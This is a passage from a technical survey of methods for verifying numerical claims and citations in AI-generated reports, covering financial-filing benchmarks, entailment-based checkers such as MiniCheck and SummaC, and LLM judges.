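| "Revenue rose 15% in 2025." | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Revenue was $540 thousand in 2025." | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Active users reached 2.4 million in 2025." | 0 | 1 | 0 |

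Two of the five claims have wrong-account errors, a rate of 40%. Three claims fail at least one check, so claims with wrong-account errors make up two-thirds (67%) of the failing claims. If the agent had written 15 more claims, all correct, the rate would fall to 2 out of 20, or 10%, but claims with wrong-account errors would still make up 67% of the failing claims.

The agents' error percentages also depend on which claims are counted. Wrong-account errors made up 67.5% to 81.8% of each agent's failing claims, but only 5.3% to 14.9% of all its scored claims. For Claude, 110 of 1,454 scored claims failed a check, and 90 of those were wrong-account errors, which is 81.8% of the failures and 6.2% of all scored claims. Only the percentage of all scored claims measures how often the agents made this error.

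### Where the agents went wrong

Each cell gives the share of scored claims that passed on value, the share that passed on binding, and the wrong-account rate, all in per cent:

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial statements | 98.5 / 98.2 / 1.8 | 99.6 / 99.3 / 0.7 | 91.6 / 92.5 / 5.4 |
| Deferred pay | 100.0 / 99.0 / 1.0 | 99.1 / 99.7 / 0.3 | 98.4 / 93.7 / 6.2 |
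| Form 13F holdings | 97.9 / 81.8 / 18.2 | 97.7 / 82.7 / 17.3 | 92.9 / 65.4 / 34.3 |
| All | 99.0 / 93.8 / 6.2 | 98.8 / 94.7 / 5.3 | 95.2 / 84.6 / 14.9 |

The agents rarely miscopied numbers from any type of filing. Claude and GPT-6 Astra also rarely misdescribed numbers on financial statements or deferred pay. Most of the errors involved Form 13F.

The wrong-account rate can only be calculated if the scorer keeps both the value and binding verdicts for each claim. Subtracting the binding rate from the value rate doesn't work, because claims that fail on value but pass on binding offset the wrong-account errors. On financial statements, DeepSeek's binding rate was slightly higher than its value rate, yet 5.4% of its claims were wrong-account errors.

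Questions about group totals were the hardest. About 91% of the claims passed on value, but only 42% to 49% passed on binding, depending on the agent. For questions about a single filer's position on the same form, 88% to 100% passed on binding. Group totals were 11% of the questions but produced 172 of the 394 wrong-account errors. Half of those 172 gave one filer's own position as the group's. For example, Claude reported that the Prudential group held 23,240,649 Broadcom shares, but that was the number held by its subsidiary Jennison Associates. The group held 28,526,203.

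Even the 42% to 49% pass rates may overstate how well the agents did. In 24 of the 60 group questions (40%), no other member's shares counted that quarter, so an agent that always ignored the affiliates and gave the main filer's own holding would have been right. The comparison is rough because the pass rates count claims instead of questions, but it gives little reason to think the agents were applying the group rule. The questions also come from only nine groups, which makes the exact rates uncertain.

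Comparing the claims with the reference answers would have caught most of these errors. Of the 374 wrong-account claims with a numerical reference answer, 337 gave a different number. The other 37 gave the right number but took it from the wrong place. For example, one agent correctly answered that Apple let executives defer up to 50% of their salary, but cited the fiscal 2024 statement when the question was about 2022. The answer was right only because the limit was the same in both years.

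### How reliable the verdicts are

Zhu and colleagues examined 224 of Claude's apparent failures and found that 172 were errors by the first version of the scorer. For example, it had misread dates written in words and treated a refusal to answer as a missing answer. Fixing 18 kinds of scorer error raised Claude's binding rate from 70.8% to 93.8% without any change to Claude's reports.

The researchers then applied the corrected scorer unchanged to the other two agents. Because they had tuned it on Claude's reports, it may suit Claude's writing style best.

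A financial analyst checked 360 of the scored claims against the filings. After weighting to represent all the claims, about 5% of the scorer's binding passes were wrong, and so were about 20% of its binding failures. Wrong passes still outnumbered wrong failures, because passes are much more common. The errors partly cancelled out, and the overall binding rate was 88.0% by the analyst's judgement and 90.6% by the scorer's. The analyst had already seen two language models' verdicts, which may have influenced some decisions.

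The analyst overturned 26 of the 31 sampled value failures, so miscopied numbers are probably even rarer than the table shows. The scorer was too lenient on group totals. Of the sampled group claims, the analyst rejected 11 of the 14 that the scorer had passed on binding and accepted only one of the 59 that it had failed.

Some wrong-account errors don't involve a misdescribed number. If an agent calculates correctly from the wrong inputs, its answer passes on value but fails on binding. One question was about how the value of the investment bank Jefferies' three largest positions had changed over a quarter. DeepSeek subtracted one Alphabet holding from another and correctly got $243.54 million, but it left out the largest position, a fund whose value rose by about $70.7 million. The scorer compared the Alphabet result with that fund's change. The filings would fully support a sentence saying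 that the Alphabet position grew by $243.54 million, although it wouldn't answer the question. Without mismatches of this kind, wrong-account errors fall to between 54% and 72% of the failing claims.

In other cases the agent may never have seen the right figure. Zhu and colleagues ran standard queries with the same limits as the agents' searches, and found all the necessary evidence for 57% of the questions they could test, but for only 10% of those about a manager's three largest positions. An agent that finds one firm's report and misses two others can't work out the group total, though it could say so. Claude and GPT-6 Astra each declined to give about 17% to 18% of the requested answers, and DeepSeek declined to give 3%.

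The rates also leave out claims the scorer couldn't check, mostly because the cited passage contained no figure with a reference record. These made up 37% of Claude's claims, 21% of DeepSeek's and 4% of GPT-6 Astra's, so the published rates are not a fair ranking of the three.

### Checkers that give one verdict

NumTrace depends on reference answers prepared in advance, so it can test an agent but can't check a newly written report. Three other systems compare some of the same fields without being given the answer:

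| | Fields it compares | Where the correct record comes from | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinGround | value, unit, period, entity | cells in the tables it retrieves | supported, contradicted or unverifiable |
| VeriFin | value, measure, period, unit | XBRL facts | verified, violated or no verdict |
| FinVerify | period, unit, scale, entity, accounting basis | quotations and XBRL facts | accept, reject or no verdict |
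| NumTrace | value and all five parts of the binding | reference answers | separate verdicts on value, binding and support |

*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) splits an answer into claims and sorts them into six types, including numerical, temporal and computational. For a numerical claim, it extracts the value, unit, period and entity and looks for a matching table cell. For a computational claim, it picks a formula from a list of 47, finds the inputs and repeats the calculation. One of the paper's examples, similar to the running example, is a claim that revenue grew 15% over the year when it actually grew 8%.

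A small language model then gives the final verdict, which doesn't separate a wrong value from a wrong meaning. An editor would learn that the source contradicts the revenue claim, but not that 15% is the growth in users.

FinGround detected wrong claims with an F1 score of 91.4 out of 100. F1 is high only if a system finds most of the wrong claims and raises few false alarms. Of the six claim types, numerical claims had the lowest score, at 88.1. On 50 claims whose values were wrong by no more than 5%, FinGround caught only 71.4%. An exact comparison of values should catch nearly all of them, but Guo and colleagues found that the model that matches claims to evidence made mistakes when the differences were small. The test answers came from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, which are now old models. The scores also don't show how many of the errors were misattributed numbers.

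*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) checks a claimed number by recalculating it instead of looking for it in the source. A language model identifies from the question which measures, period and unit the answer needs. A program then finds the matching XBRL facts and a documented formula, calculates the expected value, and accepts the claim if the difference is within rounding. If the program can't find a fact or formula, it gives no verdict.

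VeriFin would take revenue of $540 million and $500 million from the annual report's tagged accounts, calculate growth of 8%, and reject the 15% figure. It would probably give no verdict on the correct claim "Active users rose 15% in 2025", because there would be no tagged figures for users.

Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on answers from six models to three sets of questions, and it accepted no answer known to be wrong. In some cases there were few wrong answers to catch. GPT-5.5, for example, got only three of the 600 questions in the largest set wrong, by the published counts. That set also suits VeriFin well, because the researchers built it from the calculation links in companies' filings, which VeriFin uses for its checks.

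On 403 questions about other financial reports, it rejected 71 correct answers from one small model and accepted 62. Some of these rejections came from its own binding errors. In one case, it checked a correct answer for fiscal 2025 against the facts for 2026.

*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach, with more rules about which figures belong together. One agent in the study compared a Walmart ratio for fiscal 2025 with a Tesla ratio for fiscal 2024. Each figure could be right by itself, so the error appears only when a program compares the two periods.

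Guan and colleagues used the same 600 answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, as Hall and colleagues did, so the published counts can be compared directly:

| | VeriFin | FinVerify |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 455 | 484 |
| Correct answers rejected | 46 | 17 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 92 | 94 |
| No verdict | 7 | 4 |

Both did well because these questions are based on tagged facts and formulas. FinVerify did much worse on 357 longer analyses by AI agents, which often combined several claims. It accepted 21 of the 190 wrong analyses and only 69 of the 167 correct ones. Of the other 98 correct analyses, it rejected 65 and gave no verdict on 33.

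FinVerify also has a language model fill in the period, unit and entity for each figure. A program checks that the model's quotation appears in the source and contains the number, but it doesn't check the other fields. If the model quotes the annual report's sentence but records 15% as revenue growth, the quotation passes the check even though the record is wrong. Guan and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, but they note that an answer can pass when its calculation is consistent, even if it starts from the wrong item.

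### The cost of writing the rules

A checker needs rules for what counts as a match, and finance alone requires many. Zhu and colleagues listed 216 that affect NumTrace's reference answers. Of these, 22 come from an outside authority, such as the SEC's instructions, and the other 194 are the researchers' own choices. Other reasonable choices would change some of the answers. For 9 of the 12 questions about long-term debt, for example, the researchers counted the part due within a year as long-term, although the XBRL definition doesn't require this.

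Applying an official unit rule can give the wrong value if the filer didn't follow it. In 13 quarterly reports, share prices suggested that the manager had used a different unit from the one the SEC required. NumTrace still applies the official unit, so its reference values for those reports are probably wrong by a factor of 1,000.

Hall and colleagues compiled 59 definitions of financial measures and 126 concepts for VeriFin, and wrote 19 of the definitions specifically for FinanceBench questions. Guo and colleagues estimate that adapting FinGround to another country's filings would take 2,500 to 3,000 labelled examples, and that adding a new type of claim would take about 200.

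Little of this work carries over to another subject. A checker for blood tests would need different fields and its own rules for converting units. Most web pages have neither tags nor an official rulebook. One company may count anyone who logs in during a month as an active user, while another counts only people who log in every day. Somebody has to find both definitions before a checker can compare the companies' user numbers.

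## Models trained to judge whether a text implies a claim

An entailment model learns from labelled pairs of texts, so it doesn't need rules for each kind of figure. It works on any sentence, whether or not the source has tags or tables. The annual report's sentence contradicts "Revenue rose 15% in 2025", so a perfect model would reject that claim. Real models often rely on how much of a claim's wording matches the source, and they may accept this claim because every word of it occurs there.

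### From two texts to a verdict

The model reads the source and the claim together and returns three probabilities that add up to 1, for "entailed", "contradicted" and "neutral". A check accepts the claim if the probability of entailment exceeds a threshold, usually 0.5. With the annual report's sentence as the source, the results might look like this (the probabilities are invented):

| Claim | Entailed | Contradicted | Neutral | Verdict |
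|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Revenue rose 8% in 2025." | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 | accept |
| "Profit rose 12% in 2025." | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.92 | reject |
| "Revenue rose 15% in 2025", if the model links 15% to users | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.05 | reject |
| "Revenue rose 15% in 2025", if the shared words mislead the model | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.05 | accept |

With a higher threshold, the check accepts fewer false claims but also fewer correct ones. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024), which introduces a family of small models for checking claims against documents, reports that most checkers return scores near one end of the scale or the other. Small changes to the threshold therefore have little effect, and a model that misreads the 15% will probably return a score near the wrong end.

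MiniCheck merges "contradicted" and "neutral" into one class, "unsupported". An editor who sees that verdict can't tell whether the source gives a different figure or none at all.

### Sources longer than a sentence

Most training data for entailment models pairs one sentence with another, and the models do badly on whole documents. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a model assigned a probability of 0.91 that a document entailed a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the document supported the third sentence.

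Their remedy was to split both texts into sentences and score every pair. These are the entailment probabilities for the same example:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
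| **Highest** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

The highest score in each column measures how well the best document sentence supports that column's summary sentence. The simpler version of SummaC averages these three scores to get 0.67 for the whole summary. Without the third sentence, the average would be 0.985. An average can hide a single error, since 0.67 would still pass a threshold of 0.5. A check on individual claims should therefore use the column scores.

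A second version of SummaC learns to combine all the scores in a column instead of taking only the highest. Its balanced accuracy on six sets of summaries was 74.4%, five percentage points higher than earlier methods. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, so a check that accepts everything scores 50%.

Scoring each source sentence separately against the claim fails when the support is spread over several sentences. If one sentence says that all amounts are in thousands and another gives the amount, neither alone supports the full claim.

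### Scoring citations with an entailment model

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, turned entailment into a measure of how well an answer cites its sources. Their benchmark, ALCE, splits each answer into statements and gives each statement and its cited passages to TRUE, an entailment model with 11 billion parameters. Write φ(*P*, *s*) = 1 if the model decides that passages *P* entail statement *s*, and 0 if not. ALCE then calculates two scores:

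- **Citation recall** is 1 for a statement if it has at least one citation and φ(all its cited passages joined together, *s*) = 1. Otherwise it is 0.
- **Citation precision** is 1 for a citation if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if it doesn't entail the statement by itself and the remaining citations entail it without help.

An answer's recall is the average over its statements, and its precision is the average over its citations. Both measure the answer's citations, unlike a check's precision and recall, which measure the check's decisions.

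Suppose an answer says "Revenue rose 8% in 2025" and cites two passages. Passage A is the annual report's sentence, and passage B says only "Revenue rose in 2025".

| Test | Result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| φ(A and B, *s*) | 1 | citation recall is 1 |
| φ(A, *s*) | 1 | A has a precision of 1 |
| φ(B, *s*) | 0 | B may be irrelevant |
| φ(A, *s*), with B removed | 1 | B is irrelevant and has a precision of 0 |

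The statement has a citation recall of 100% and a citation precision of 50%. The precision score is harsh because passage B supports part of the statement, a weakness Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Their human annotators could rate a citation as partially supporting a statement, and such citations counted as precise if the cited passages together fully supported the statement.

Joining the passages helps with comparisons, which can get low factuality scores in Nomad because it rates one source at a time. For example, if a page is cited for each company in the statement that Alder earned more from subscriptions than Birch, the two pages together entail the statement. Removing either page would leave the statement unsupported, so both citations count as precise.

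ALCE's verdicts matched human judgements 85.1% of the time for citation recall and 77.6% for citation precision. But errors by the entailment model carry over directly into both scores. If TRUE wrongly classifies passage A as supporting "Revenue rose 15% in 2025", the false claim scores 100% on both.

Selecting answers by such a score also makes the score less reliable. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. On one set of questions, this raised citation recall from 75.3 to 83.9 by the automatic measure, but only from 74.7 to 79.3 by human judgement. Some of the gain evidently came from choosing answers whose errors the entailment model had missed.

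### How MiniCheck learned to check claims

Real errors with reliable labels are scarce, so Tang, Laban and Durrett had GPT-4 help create 14,000 training examples by two methods. In the first, they started from a claim written by a person:

1. GPT-3.5 split the claim into single facts.
2. GPT-4 wrote two sentences for each fact that would support it only in combination.
3. GPT-4 wrote a document containing all of these sentences, which therefore supported the claim.
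4. GPT-4 wrote further versions that each left out one sentence. Versions that no longer supported the claim became examples of missing support.

The claim "Revenue rose 8% in 2025" could be supported by two sentences together, "The company took in $500 million in 2024" and "Sales reached $540 million the following year." A document with both sentences supports the claim, but removing either one leaves it unsupported. A model trained on many such pairs of documents has to combine sentences, which SummaC can't do because it scores each pair of sentences separately.

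The second method started from real documents. GPT-4 summarised each third of a document in one sentence, and the researchers removed sentences from the text one at a time to see which facts in the summary lost their support. They also paired each summary sentence with the other two thirds of the document, which sometimes repeated the same information.

The best version of MiniCheck has 770 million parameters. Its training data includes 21,000 examples from ANLI, an existing entailment dataset, chosen because earlier models had got them wrong. On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of human-labelled claims, MiniCheck scored 74.7 and GPT-4 scored 75.3. These scores are balanced accuracy averaged over the datasets in the collection. Checking the collection's 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. Splitting each claim into single facts before checking it lowered MiniCheck's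 score by 1.4 points.

The unsupported examples in the synthetic data mostly train the model to detect missing information. A typical example would pair the revenue claim with a document that mentions only the growth in users. None of the steps deliberately attaches a figure to the wrong thing, as when a document gives both growth rates and the claim mixes them up, though ANLI may contain some examples of that kind. *ThinknCheck* (2026), which presents a one-billion-parameter checker that writes out its reasoning before the verdict, reports that MiniCheck also has difficulty with claims that take several steps to verify.

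### Checkers in late 2026

LLM-AggreFact now has 11 datasets and 29,320 test claims. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) lists the leading scores as of mid-November 2026. The top five published systems score between 78.5 and 79.5. All five are decision models, which assign probabilities to a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The leader, nimble-v4-max from Bespoke Labs, averages about 78 on the original ten datasets, less than four points above MiniCheck's 2024 score.

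An average near 79 still leaves many errors undetected. Hobbs and Hinson ran two commercial decision models over the full test set:

| | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First decision model | 89.1% | 66.6% |
| Second decision model | 88.4% | 66.3% |
| GauntletScore | 81.9% | 77.2% |

Each decision model accepted about a third of the unsupported claims. GauntletScore, which the researchers' company sells, combines the answers of three models. It scored 79.51 overall and rejected more unsupported claims, but also more supported ones.

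GauntletScore's biggest lead was on summaries of long news articles, where it caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries and the first decision model caught 21. The extra errors it caught were mostly single wrong details in otherwise accurate summaries, such as two sides swapped or a wrong time or quantity. AI agents classified these errors, and nobody checked their work by hand. The sample is also small, but the errors resemble misattributed numbers.

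GauntletScore also has a rule that compares the numbers in the claim with those in the source. When this rule decided the verdict, it correctly rejected 29 unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 107 supported ones. These were about half a per cent of the unsupported claims in the test set and about half a per cent of the supported ones, so the rule did roughly as much harm as good.

A good average on these datasets doesn't guarantee good results on a new task. *PremiseCheck* (2026) describes a program that looks for factual errors in peer reviews of scientific papers. With a decision model as the verifier, the program ranked an incorrect comment as more suspicious than a correct one 63.0% of the time. With the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, it did so only 54.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

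### Claims made from the source's own words

Entailment models can do well on ordinary tests by looking for shared words. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy et al., 2019) introduced HANS, a test that exposes this by using sentence pairs that share words but differ in meaning. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", although every word of the second sentence appears in the first.

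In tests, four leading models, including Google's BERT, behaved as if they had learned to treat word overlap between two texts as entailment. *SesameBERT* (2019) reports that BERT did well on MNLI, a standard entailment test, but poorly on HANS, which tests for this error. Pairs with high overlap but no entailment were probably too rare in the MNLI training data to teach the models otherwise.

The claim "Revenue rose 15% in 2025" resembles the HANS examples because it reuses the source's words but changes how they fit together. "Turnover grew by 8%" would be correct but shares fewer words with the source, so a model that relied on shared words would score the false claim higher.

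These models also had trouble with numbers. *EQUATE* (Ravichander, Naik and colleagues, 2019) collects five sets of sentence pairs that require some reasoning about quantities. One source sentence puts a candidate at 48% of the vote with 99.6% of precincts counted. To recognize that this implies the candidate will fall short of 50%, a model has to work out that the remaining precincts can't make up the difference.

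Another pair is closer to a case of a misattributed number. The source says that the drug company Teva will have sales of about $7 billion a year after a deal closes, and the claim is that Teva earns $7 billion a year. The figure matches, but the source gives it as a forecast that depends on the deal.

On average, the nine published models that Ravichander and colleagues tested did no better than a program that always chose the most common label. A program with explicit rules for quantities beat the best model by 24.2% on the artificial arithmetic tests but did 8.1% worse on natural text, where it had trouble with the wording. These models are long out of date, but understanding a quantity and understanding the sentence around it are still separate skills, and a checker needs both.

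### Tests that change the number

Aarnes and Setty (2025), in *NumPert*, devised six ways to alter the numbers in real claims from fact-checking websites. In a follow-up, Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, used these alterations to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They compared it with the same model trained only on unaltered claims. In the table, the examples alter "Revenue rose 8%", and the percentages show how often each model gave the right verdict on true claims before and after the alteration made them false:

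| Alteration | Example | Trained on unaltered claims | Trained on altered claims too |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the claim is true) | "rose 8%" | 95.8% | 93.2% |
| Wrong number in another form, such as words | "rose twelve per cent" | 7.4% | 96.3% |
| Wrong approximate number | "rose about 11%" | 8.6% | 95.7% |
| Wrong range | "rose between 10% and 12%" | 9.5% | 95.8% |
| Random number of the same length | "rose 3%" | 12.5% | 99.5% |
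| Negative number | "rose −8%" | 7.7% | 98.1% |
| Hidden number | "rose #%" | 5.6% | 100% |

The model accepted about nine in ten of the false versions when its training data included no altered claims, evidently because it had learned to judge claims mostly by topic and wording. Adding altered claims to the training data raised its average accuracy on the false versions from 8.7% to 97.7%.

GPT-5.4 Pro, an older OpenAI model without this training, averaged 74.0%. It rejected 86% to 93% of the false claims in the four groups with wrong, approximate, range or random numbers, but only 39% of those with negative numbers and 17% of those with hidden numbers. Claims with hidden numbers may not count as false, since "Revenue rose #%" states no number that could be wrong.

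The training didn't always carry over to new kinds of alteration. A version trained on every kind except hidden numbers rejected only 13% of claims with hidden numbers, while one trained on every kind except random numbers rejected 94% of claims with random numbers. None of the six alterations attaches a correct number to the wrong thing, so it is hard to predict how the model would handle that error. Most of the wrong values probably don't occur in the evidence, so a simple number search might have caught many of them.

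### Five labels for a wrong quantity

A benchmark by Zhang (2026), in *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers*, includes values attached to the wrong entity. It has 1,500 pairs, each with a source sentence from a scientific paper and a one-sentence summary. The sources cover biomedicine, materials science and computer science in roughly equal parts. Every summary has one of five labels:

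| Label | What the summary does | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | restates the source, even if in other units | 95 °C becomes 368.15 K | 333 |
| Unit error | uses a unit for a different kind of quantity | 12 nM becomes 12 mg/mL | 236 |
| Scale error | gives a value at least ten times too large or too small | 92% becomes 9.2% | 240 |
| Relation error | reverses a comparison, ties a value to the wrong entity, or changes a value by a factor of less than ten | "after 24 h" becomes "after 48 h" | 290 |
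| Unsupported | adds a record, a cause or statistical significance | "the highest ever reported" | 401 |

In the unit example, nM measures the number of molecules in a volume, while mg/mL measures their mass. If a summary has several errors, it gets the first label that applies in this order: "unsupported", unit error, scale error, relation error.

"Revenue rose 15% in 2025" would be a relation error both because the 15% refers to users and because it differs from the correct 8% by a factor of less than ten. Since the label covers both kinds of error, a high score for relation errors doesn't show that a checker can recognise misattributed numbers. Zhang doesn't report a separate score for values tied to the wrong entity.

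The main measure is macro-F1. For each label, precision *P* is the share of a system's uses of the label that are right, and recall *R* is the share of pairs with that label that the system finds. F1 combines them, and macro-F1 is the plain average over the five labels:

> F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)
>
> macro-F1 = (sum of the five F1 scores) / 5

A program that labels every summary "correct" finds all 333 correct ones, so its recall for that label is 1. Its precision is 333/1,500, or 0.222, which gives an F1 of 0.363. The other four labels score 0, so the macro-F1 is 0.363/5, or 0.073.

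The table includes ModernBERT, a 400-million-parameter language model that classifies text instead of writing it. Zhang tested it with ordinary entailment training and again after fine-tuning it on the benchmark.

| System | Macro-F1 | F1 for "correct" | F1 for "relation error" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls every summary correct | 0.073 | 0.363 | 0.000 |
| VeriFastScore | 0.073 | 0.363 | 0.000 |
| Granite Guardian | 0.155 | 0.000 | 0.144 |
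| FactCG | 0.184 | 0.440 | 0.077 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 0.229 | 0.353 | 0.145 |
| ModernBERT, entailment training only | 0.275 | 0.671 | 0.152 |
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | 0.295 | 0.714 | 0.150 |
| Zhang's rule-based program | 0.537 | 0.413 | 0.358 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 0.899 | 0.855 | 0.892 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.908 | 0.919 | 0.881 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.951 | 0.957 | 0.940 |
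| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.973 | 0.983 | 0.959 |

### Why the yes-or-no checkers score so low

The six ready-made checkers, including VeriFastScore and the smaller MiniCheck, only classify a summary as supported or unsupported by the source. To compare them with the other systems, Zhang converted their verdicts into the five labels with a fixed rule. A summary classified as supported was labelled "correct". One classified as unsupported kept the label "unsupported" if it contained an added phrase such as "the highest". It was labelled "relation error" if it reversed a comparison, and "unit error" in all other cases.

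The rule never produces "scale error", so each of these checkers scores exactly 0 on that label. A checker that rejects a summary for assigning a value to the wrong entity usually gets no credit either, because the rule labels the rejection "unit error".

Even a checker that accepted every correct summary and rejected every wrong one would do badly. Suppose the rule identified every unsupported summary and labelled all 240 scale errors as "unit error". Its macro-F1 would be about 0.73 if it also recognised all the relation errors, and about 0.49 if it recognised none.

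On tests with only two labels, the same kind of checker scores much higher. *InFi-Check* (2026) reports an average macro-F1 of 81.4 out of 100 for MiniCheck on six sets of yes-or-no questions, although these don't focus on numbers.

The F1 for "correct" is a fairer comparison because it depends only on which summaries a checker accepts. By this measure the smaller MiniCheck scores 0.714 and the fine-tuned ModernBERT 0.855, a much narrower gap. VeriFastScore has the same scores as the program that calls everything correct, and Granite Guardian didn't accept a single correct summary, so perhaps these two didn't work properly with the test's format.

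ModernBERT also had an advantage over the ready-made checkers because it was trained on 1,200 labelled pairs of the same kind as the test pairs. Zhang divided the pairs into five parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other four. The 1,500 summaries come from only 741 source sentences, and Zhang balanced the parts by label, so summaries of the same sentence could have ended up in both the training and the test data.

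### Errors that models wrote and labelled

Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote all the summaries, following instructions that specified a source sentence and the type of error to make. Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini then each labelled the summaries. They agreed on 1,360 of the 1,500 (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.882), and Claude Opus 4.7 decided the other 140.

One person checked 50 summaries and agreed with the final label on 47. All three disagreements were between "scale error" and "relation error", in cases where the value was off by less than a factor of ten. This suggests the labels are mostly sound, but 50 is a small sample, and deliberate errors may be easier to spot than accidental ones.

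Claude Opus 4.7 got the highest score, but it had also set the final label for 9.3% of the pairs. It probably gave many of the same answers on those pairs when tested, so its small lead over GPT-5.5 may not mean much.

### The same temperature in another unit

Fine-tuned ModernBERT's overall score didn't reflect its difficulty with unit conversions. Zhang converted quantities in correct summaries to equivalent units, such as 95 °C to 368.15 K or 0.5 mol/L to 500 mmol/L. The summaries were still correct, but the model accepted only 66 of the 181 (36.5%). It labelled 99 of the others as scale errors, apparently because the numbers looked so different.

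An older study may explain part of this. In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) found that BERT represented large numbers imprecisely. A small network they trained to find the largest of five numbers from BERT's representations was right only 52% of the time for numbers up to 9,999. They suspected this was because BERT splits numbers into pieces, which can differ even when two values are close. But ModernBERT is a newer model, and unit conversion also requires knowing how the units relate.

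Zhang fixed the weakness by adding about 155 converted examples to each set of 1,200 training pairs. A program made the conversions from a table of units, so no person or language model had to label them. Accuracy on the rewritten summaries rose to 98.2%, and macro-F1 increased from 0.899 to 0.902.

The same code produced the conversions for training and testing, so the result may be worse for conversions that the code doesn't cover. On 206 scientific claims from another dataset, the repair raised the model's macro-F1 for yes-or-no verdicts from 0.791 to 0.828. The model accepted 71.4% of the supported claims, up from 62.9%, but the share of contradicted claims it rejected fell slightly, from 97.0% to 95.1%.

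All the converted summaries in both training and testing were correct, so a model could have passed this test by accepting any number in a new unit. Zhang doesn't report whether the repaired model would reject an incorrect conversion, such as 95 °C rewritten as 386.15 K.

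## General language models as judges of cited claims

An LLM judge can be instructed in ordinary language to accept a converted unit or a rounded figure, without retraining. But its verdicts depend heavily on those instructions and on the source text supplied with them. The same judge may accept a claim when given a whole page but reject it when given only one paragraph.

### From a link to a verdict

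To check a cited claim, a typical program goes through five steps:

1. It finds each citation in the report and pairs it with the sentence it belongs to.
2. It fetches the page behind the link.
3. It selects the passage that the judge will read.
4. It puts the claim and the passage into a prompt.
5. It records the judge's verdict and the words that the judge quotes in support.

Even pairing claims with sources can cause errors. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) built a program that applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Models often cite this way, but not always. Suppose a paragraph gives the growth in users without a citation, then the growth in revenue with a link to the company's accounts. The program checks both sentences against the accounts, and the sentence about users fails if the accounts don't mention user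 growth.

If the judge has to quote the supporting words, a program can check part of its work. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) applies a similar check to a judge that decides whether an AI agent has completed a task. The judge must cite numbered pieces of evidence, and the program changes any verdict without valid evidence to "unknown". Like FinVerify's check on quotations, this catches invented evidence but not misread evidence.

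### How much text the judge reads

A short passage may leave out the words that settle the question, while a long one contains more figures to confuse:

| Text given to the judge | "Revenue rose 8% in 2025" | "Revenue rose 15% in 2025" |
|---|---|---|
| Only "Active users rose 15% to 2.3 million in 2025" | Rejected, although the full source supports it | Rejected, but only because revenue isn't mentioned |
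| The full sentence | Accepted | Rejected, because revenue rose 8% |
| The whole annual report | Accepted, if the judge finds the sentence | Rejected, unless another 15% misleads the judge |

Onweller and colleagues cut the source to its first 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words, when a judge decides whether a page is on the right topic. That is probably enough to recognise the topic, but the first 800 words of an annual report may not include any financial results.

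*CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence on longer texts by testing how well models answer questions about PDFs and point to their evidence. Four Qwen models' answer scores rose by 2 to 5 points out of 100 when they received only the pages with the evidence instead of the full document, and by 5 to 13 points when they received the one relevant document instead of several. The models were answering questions rather than judging claims, but both tasks require finding the right line.

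### How many verdicts to allow

The set of verdicts available can change an audit's result more than the choice of model. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) examined 234 answers from a system built on an early open model, Vicuna-13B. The cited evidence fully supported 44.4% of the answers and partly supported another 24.8%. If the audit allows only two verdicts, the system's citation accuracy is 44% when partial support counts as a failure and 69% when it counts as a pass.

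The false revenue claim is treated differently under each of these scales:

| Verdicts available | Likely verdict on "Revenue rose 15% in 2025" |
|---|---|
| Supported, not supported | Not supported |
| Fully, partially or not supported | Possibly "partially", since revenue did rise in 2025 |
| Supported, contradicted, unknown | Contradicted |
| Some key points supported, almost unrelated | Some key points supported |

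The last scale comes from a prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents. The scale measures whether a citation is relevant, so the annual report counts as a good citation for the false claim. A high score therefore doesn't show that a claim is accurate.

A middle verdict, such as "partly supported", is useful for a sentence with several facts, but it can hide a misattributed number. If a sentence that is right except for its figure gets the same verdict as one that only adds a harmless detail, an editor can't tell them apart. Separating "contradicted" from "unknown", which MiniCheck doesn't do, is more helpful.

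*LLM-as-an-Improver* also records the judge's confidence. The judge ends its answer with one of three letters, and the program reads the probability the model gave each. Any probability given to other answers counts towards "unknown". A user could then send close decisions to a person, but this would miss cases where the judge misreads the 15% with high confidence.

### One supporting source or several

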